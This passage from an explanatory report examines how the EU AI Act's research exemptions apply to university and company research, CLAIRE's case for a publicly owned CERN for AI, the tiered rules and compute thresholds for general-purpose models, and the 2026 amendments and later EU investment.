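This establishes that a university can be a provider, but not that every upload is commercial. Under the Commission's guide to EU product law, which Wernick and Meding also discuss, the criteria include how regularly someone supplies a product and why, and occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists are excluded. A university hospital that maintains a tool for twenty other hospitals looks like a commercial supplier, while a group that uploads weights once so that others can check a paper looks much more like an occasional, non-commercial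 one.

Philipp Hacker and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion to Wernick and Meding, but for a different reason. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which quotes them, they argued that a public release is unlikely to have research as its "sole purpose", since anyone can then use the system for anything. That is a good reason to think that Article 2(6) no longer applies. But losing the exemption does not create any duties unless the group also places the system on the market or puts it into service, which again depends on the meaning of "commercial".

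The group has another defence if it uploads only the weights, because the duties for high-risk AI fall on providers of *systems*, and bare weights are a model. If the group adds a web page where doctors can upload a scan and get an answer, it has probably built a system. Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers could reduce their risk by relying on this distinction or by stating that the model is for research only, but neither is certain to work. The distinction would not help a group that released a large language model, because the Act regulates general-purpose models directly and gives open-source releases only partial relief.

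Finally, the group tries the network on a hospital ward, where doctors see its warnings while treating patients. This is testing in real-world conditions, so the Article 2(8) exemption no longer applies. The group could instead rely on Article 2(6), which has no exception for such testing, and argue that the trial serves only to answer a scientific question, such as whether the warnings lead to faster diagnosis. That argument is plausible if the group has no plans for a product, but much weaker if the trial is meant to support an application to sell the device. Even in a purely scientific trial, a regulator could object that software which changes a patient's treatment also serves medical care, so research isn't its sole purpose.

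Without Article 2(6), the group needs another legal route. Article 60 of the Act allows real-world tests before release if the tester has an approved plan and, generally, the informed consent of the people involved. Staff must also be able to disregard the system's output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, extended Article 60 to medical devices. The group now has a clear route to a lawful trial, but it must also meet the separate rules on clinical studies.

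### Too narrow for scientists, too wide for companies

Some see no problem for scientists. *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025), a guide for people who write research software, says the Act regulates products on the European market "and not the AI models developed for research". The Commission has described the law similarly. This is probably right for most university work, because most research software is neither high-risk nor a general-purpose model, and the Act would impose few duties on it even without an exemption.

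Wernick and Meding concede that regulators are unlikely to make research organisations a priority. But they worry that university lawyers, faced with possible fines of up to €15 million for breaches of the high-risk rules, will tell scientists not to publish. Major AI conferences encourage authors to release code and models so that others can check their results, so such caution would harm science. Wernick and Meding put the chance that the Act will affect research at more than 50%, mainly by analogy with the EU's data protection law, which caused difficulties for medical research. This estimate is an informed guess, and they present no case of a researcher who withheld a model because of the Act.

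They are more convincing about research that involves companies. A corporate laboratory that uploads a model can hardly claim that it gives its work away only occasionally, even if its scientists do the same work as university scientists. In a joint project, one partner's upload might bring the whole project under the Act before anyone has decided to make a product.

But an exemption is also easiest to abuse in company research. Wernick and Meding cite the legal scholar Liane Colonna's concern that commercial developers could use the research exemptions to avoid their duties. A company could describe product development as science, or keep a system in service internally for years under a research label. Article 2(6) sets no time limit, and whether it applies depends on the purpose of the work, not on who does it. Commentators have accepted that a unit such as Google Health could qualify in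 some circumstances.

The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations considers AI systems exempt from the Act if companies use them solely for research and development of medicines, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One objection is that a drug company's research aims at a product. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* partly supports this objection, finding that Article 2(6) exempts scientific research but not product-oriented research. The industry can answer that its product is the medicine, and that the AI is only a tool for studying molecules and is never sold. The Act does not define "scientific research", so its text does not settle the matter. The exemption would make little difference for software that merely suggests promising molecules, because that is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses.

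Legislators could meet both concerns by stating that publishing a model with a scientific paper does not count as placing it on the market, and by denying that protection to anyone who later supplies the model as a product or service. Wernick and Meding want something similar, asking the Commission to clarify when academic publication triggers duties and whether research-only licences are valid, without giving companies a way to avoid the rules.

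The 2026 amendments left Articles 2(6) and 2(8) unchanged but postponed the main high-risk requirements, to December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices, which gives the group with the lung scanner more time. EU officials had already published questions and answers on AI in medical devices in June 2025 that covered the research exemption, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* (2025). Researchers and companies still wanted more guidance, and in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission acknowledged requests for it on both provisions, especially for medicines and medical devices, and promised to make it a priority.

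## The 2023 statement, general-purpose models and the effect on innovation

In 2021 CLAIRE had objected to both the proposed Act and the accompanying funding. In 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it concentrated on the funding. In *AI made in Europe: boost it or lose it*, dated 26 June 2023, Holger Hoos, Morten Irgens and five colleagues wrote on CLAIRE's behalf that EU investment in AI had "mostly failed".

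### The argument for a CERN for AI

CLAIRE began with the growing reliance of European industry and public services on large generative models that a few companies outside Europe developed and controlled. It argued that AI tools carry social values, so a continent that imports them gives up cultural as well as economic independence. It added that users did not understand the models' weaknesses well, and that the models failed the EU's own requirements for trustworthy AI.

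CLAIRE expected the AI Act to succeed, "at least to some measure", in protecting people and organisations from harmful uses. But protection does not create a European supplier. CLAIRE wrote that "Regulation without innovation will fail to solve this problem", referring to the loss of sovereignty, not to harmful uses.

CLAIRE thought investment had failed to produce a European supplier because the Commission funded many modest projects and relied on coordination to turn them into something large. Generative models need AI-specific computing in one place, on a scale that CLAIRE said did not exist in Europe. It therefore called for a CERN for AI, a publicly owned centre with its own computers, much like the hub it had wanted since 2018. It also asked for immediate funding for generative AI, ERC grants for AI researchers and stronger leadership inside the Commission, but did not specify how much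 money it wanted.

That October Hoos and Irgens gave a political explanation in Science Business. They wrote that the Commission in effect returns its funds to the member states and does little to coordinate this spending with national programmes, whereas American AI companies had concentrated people, data and computers on clear objectives.

The American example is good evidence for concentration but weaker evidence for a public centre, because the American companies answered to investors and did not have to satisfy two dozen governments. CLAIRE also asked for "large-scale and long-term investment" in the existing networks of research centres, which is hard to reconcile with its diagnosis because those networks were dispersed, modest projects. Both requests are defensible, since a central facility needs strong laboratories to send people to it. But in that case the amount of money may have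 mattered as much as how the Commission distributed it, and CLAIRE offered no evidence to separate the two effects.

### The genome comparison

CLAIRE compared the situation to the 1990s, when the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome for profit. According to CLAIRE, governments then launched a massive US-led public effort to make the genome and the ability to sequence it available to all.

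Europe would have to start behind the companies and catch up, and the Human Genome Project is no precedent for that because the public side started first. The public project began in 1990, and Celera started in 1998. The public laboratories sped up once they had a rival, and the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. This shows that an established public programme can keep pace with a company.

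The genome project had an end point, and a published sequence stays useful, whereas a language model loses much of its value when a better one appears. A public centre would therefore have to keep paying for new training runs, which is a reason to prefer a permanent institution like CERN to a single project like the genome effort.

The comparison does support CLAIRE's more basic claim, that public funding can stop one company from controlling essential knowledge. Celera sold access to its data, while the public laboratories released theirs for free.

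### What Hoos said for himself

Hoos went further in his own name, signing an open letter in spring 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The letter called on AI laboratories to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In the Humboldt Foundation interview *Europe must invest in AI*, Hoos said he wanted to use the pause to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out what rules they needed. He thought a longer pause would have been better but was unrealistic. The important thing for him was that the letter had started a public debate.

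In the same interview he put the cost of a major European AI centre at about €10 billion and said that fairly well-developed plans existed. He wanted the centre to be open to the whole world. He answered those who thought Europe was too late by pointing to Airbus, which most experts had expected to lose to Boeing. CLAIRE's June statement included neither the pause nor the €10 billion, so both are Hoos's positions and not the association's.

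Hoos gave safety as his reason for supporting a six-month pause. He also wanted public models that could compete with GPT-4, so a sceptic might suspect that he wanted time for Europe to catch up, but six months would hardly have been enough to build a centre.

His estimate may be low. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that also promotes a CERN for AI, put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. Hoos gave no period or breakdown, so the figures are hard to compare, but the gap suggests that he and the think tank had quite different ambitions for the centre.

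### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, but a model that can draft contracts and write software has no single use. In December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's public release, the Council proposed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to settle the details later.

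The Parliament went further in June 2023 and wrote separate duties for foundation models, which it defined as models trained "on broad data at scale" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. According to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), the Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, came to favour tiered rules, under which developers of "high-impact" models would have to let testers attack a model before its release and outsiders audit it afterwards.

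The negotiations stalled on 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy refused to accept such rules. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the three governments circulated a paper on 18 November arguing that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. They proposed a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical data sheets, with penalties only after repeated breaches. Verfassungsblog attributed their position to pressure from two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), industry associations said that only 8% of European companies used AI, against a target of 75% for 2030, and asked legislators to give AI in Europe "a fighting chance".

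The three governments had a point, since the same model can be harmless in a spelling checker and dangerous in a clinic. But the company that builds the clinic's software often cannot examine or repair the model underneath. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) argued that it is cheaper to fix an error once in the model than a thousand times in the products built on it. A small legal-technology firm later said it had no real insight into how developers had trained the open-source models it used, and Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, observed that a developer cannot tell customers everything they need to know because it does not know what they will use the model for. Both experiences are reasons to divide the duties between developers and users.

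Under the deal of 8 December 2023, all developers of general-purpose models have basic duties, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" have more. The deal kept the code that the three governments wanted as a code of practice, which the Commission published in 2025. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes it as a way to help companies comply while technical standards are still missing. Unlike in the November proposal, the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs the code.

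CLAIRE did not take a public side in this dispute. In its June statement, it had criticised generative models without discussing whether the Act should regulate them or where to draw the tiers, and it lists no separate statement on the subject among its main news. On 13 November, three days after the talks stalled, CLAIRE and euRobotics announced a "moonshot" to make Europe a powerhouse in trustworthy AI by 2030, according to AIhub's *CLAIRE and euRobotics join forces on European AI “moonshot” proposal* (2023). They wanted to pool talent and resources to overcome dependence on foreign technology companies.

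### Two public models and the compute thresholds

The law uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, as a rough measure of capability. A common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four when the training software works out how to correct it.

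Suppose that a public laboratory trains one model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens and another with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A third, larger model serves as an example above the upper threshold.

| Parameters and tokens | Training compute | Compared with $10^{23}$ | Compared with $10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion; 4 trillion | $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.7 times | 1.7% |
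| 70 billion; 15 trillion | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 63 times | 63% |
| 400 billion; 15 trillion | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 360 times | 3.6 times |

The European Commission set the lower threshold in guidelines issued in July 2025, after asking for views in *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. This threshold is indicative, so a large model that only transcribes speech would not count. The Act itself sets the upper threshold and presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk.

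Under the research exemption, the laboratory has no duties while it is still developing the models. If their release counts as placing them on the market, which is uncertain for a university, the first two models bring the same duties even though one took 37 times as much compute. The laboratory must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
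- have a policy for respecting copyright, including the wishes of owners who have opted out of AI training;
- publish a summary of the training data.

If a public laboratory publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, only the copyright policy and the data summary are still required. Neither should stop the laboratory, provided that it records its data sources from the start.

For the third model, however, the laboratory would have to notify the Commission, test the model against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, even if it released the model under an open licence. In December 2023 Hacker thought that only GPT-4, perhaps Gemini and one or two others had crossed the threshold. If CLAIRE's proposed CERN for AI had matched GPT-4, as Hoos hoped, its model might well have crossed it too. The strictest rules would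 then have applied to the centre, so it is surprising that CLAIRE said nothing about them.

Hacker wanted the upper threshold lowered to $10^{24}$ operations, which would have covered the 70-billion-parameter model. He also recommended banning developers from releasing capable models for download, even those trained with around $10^{23}$ operations, because users can easily remove the safety features. The ban would probably have ruled out an open release of either of the first two models, whereas CLAIRE wanted state-of-the-art AI to be "available broadly and publicly". The genome comparison does little to answer Hacker's concern, since a published genome has no safety features to remove.

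Most university groups will adapt an existing model instead of training one. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that threshold is $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Training the model further on 100 billion tokens of Dutch text would take about $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 2% of the threshold.

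### Does the Act hold back innovation?

CLAIRE's claim that regulation alone cannot end dependence is hard to dispute, because Europeans who use an American model still rely on an American supplier, however well the model is documented. There is only limited evidence on the separate question of whether the Act makes European innovation harder.

The low use of AI that DIGITALEUROPE complained about in 2023 and the dependence that CLAIRE described both predate the Act, so the Act cannot have caused them, except perhaps by making companies wary of a law they expected. Hacker cited an estimate by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, that compliance would cost developers of large models roughly 1% of total development costs for a model of about $10^{24}$ operations. That share is small, but the estimate is a forecast from before the rules applied, and it leaves out the companies that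 turn models into high-risk products.

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study commissioned by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, is mainly about those companies. The researchers held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose companies and civil society groups to get a range of views, and the German AI Association, an industry body, gave them access to its networks.

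Most of the companies supported the Act's aims but found it hard to apply. N26, an online bank, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with German banking rules it already followed. Some companies avoided high-risk uses, and several expected small firms to suffer most because they have no legal departments. Empion, a recruitment-software company, said that customers hesitated but that it was not losing deals as a result.

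Hacker and colleagues did not measure costs or compare European companies with similar ones elsewhere. Their interviews took place before the main high-risk rules applied, so they recorded what companies feared and how they were preparing. The interviews are good evidence of confusion and duplicated paperwork, but they do not show how many products Europe has lost. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital-rights group, asked in reply, "what kind of innovation, and for whom?" A company that drops a risky product because it cannot show that the product is safe may be doing what legislators intended.

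### The Digital Omnibus

The EU responded to such complaints with the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly postponed the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, but Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

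The amendments also simplify obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. They make the Act stricter in one area by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks the demands on high-risk systems are excessive. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties organisation, had objected to any delay for the opposite reason, telling Hacker and colleagues that postponement would ease the pressure and lead to the same discussion a year later. Both have a case. More time helps a company that is waiting for a standard,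 but a bank with two overlapping sets of paperwork will still have both when the rules start to apply to it in December 2027, unless someone merges them.

### Investment since 2025

The Commission has moved closer to CLAIRE's position on investment, at least in its language. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen said she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission has since promoted AI gigafactories, which are very large computing sites, and a virtual institute called RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe.

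RAISE began with a €107 million pilot funded by Horizon Europe, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025). That is about 1% of what Hoos thought a centre would cost. Jan Palmowski of the Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities supported RAISE but said the full version would need "much more ambitious funding". Science Business reported that some RAISE projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. On 15 October 2026, RAISE opened an online hub where researchers can find data, computing power and expertise, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026).

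The Commission also announced €1 billion in October 2025 to speed up the use of AI in industry and the public sector, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches new strategies to lead in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That may raise productivity, but it will not reduce dependence if companies adopt American models.

CAIRNE, as CLAIRE had by then become, did not accept that any of this amounted to a CERN for AI. Its chair and deputy chair, Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, accused the Commission of taking over the term and changing its meaning. Their article appeared in early 2026 and drew on a CAIRNE report of December 2025, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). They listed six features that CAIRNE considers essential to CERN's success:

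- an international treaty as its foundation;
- public funding only, and independence from industry, single countries and the Commission;
- a governing body with one scientific and one political delegate from each country;
- substantial funding that lasts for decades;
- a single physical site;
- visiting scientists who later return home.

RAISE is a virtual institute with pilot money from an EU programme, so it lacks the treaty, the independence, the guaranteed funding and the site. The gigafactories respond better to the 2023 statement, in which CLAIRE named a lack of computing power as the obstacle to leadership in generative AI, but they do not provide a research team. The Centre for Future Generations similarly argued that a network like RAISE cannot manage the large training runs that frontier models need, and that a full CERN for AI would need its own staff.

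Supporters of such a centre disagree about its legal form. Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to found it by treaty. The Centre for Future Generations prefers a joint undertaking, a partnership that the EU can set up under its existing treaties, with private companies among the funders. The treaty CAIRNE proposes would protect the centre better from industry and from policy changes in Brussels, but it would take longer, because governments would have to negotiate and ratify it while the companies they hope to catch up with keep training new models. EU leaders were still discussing how to build a European AI industry when they met in Dublin on 13 November 2026, with Mistral's chief executive and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton taking part, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).
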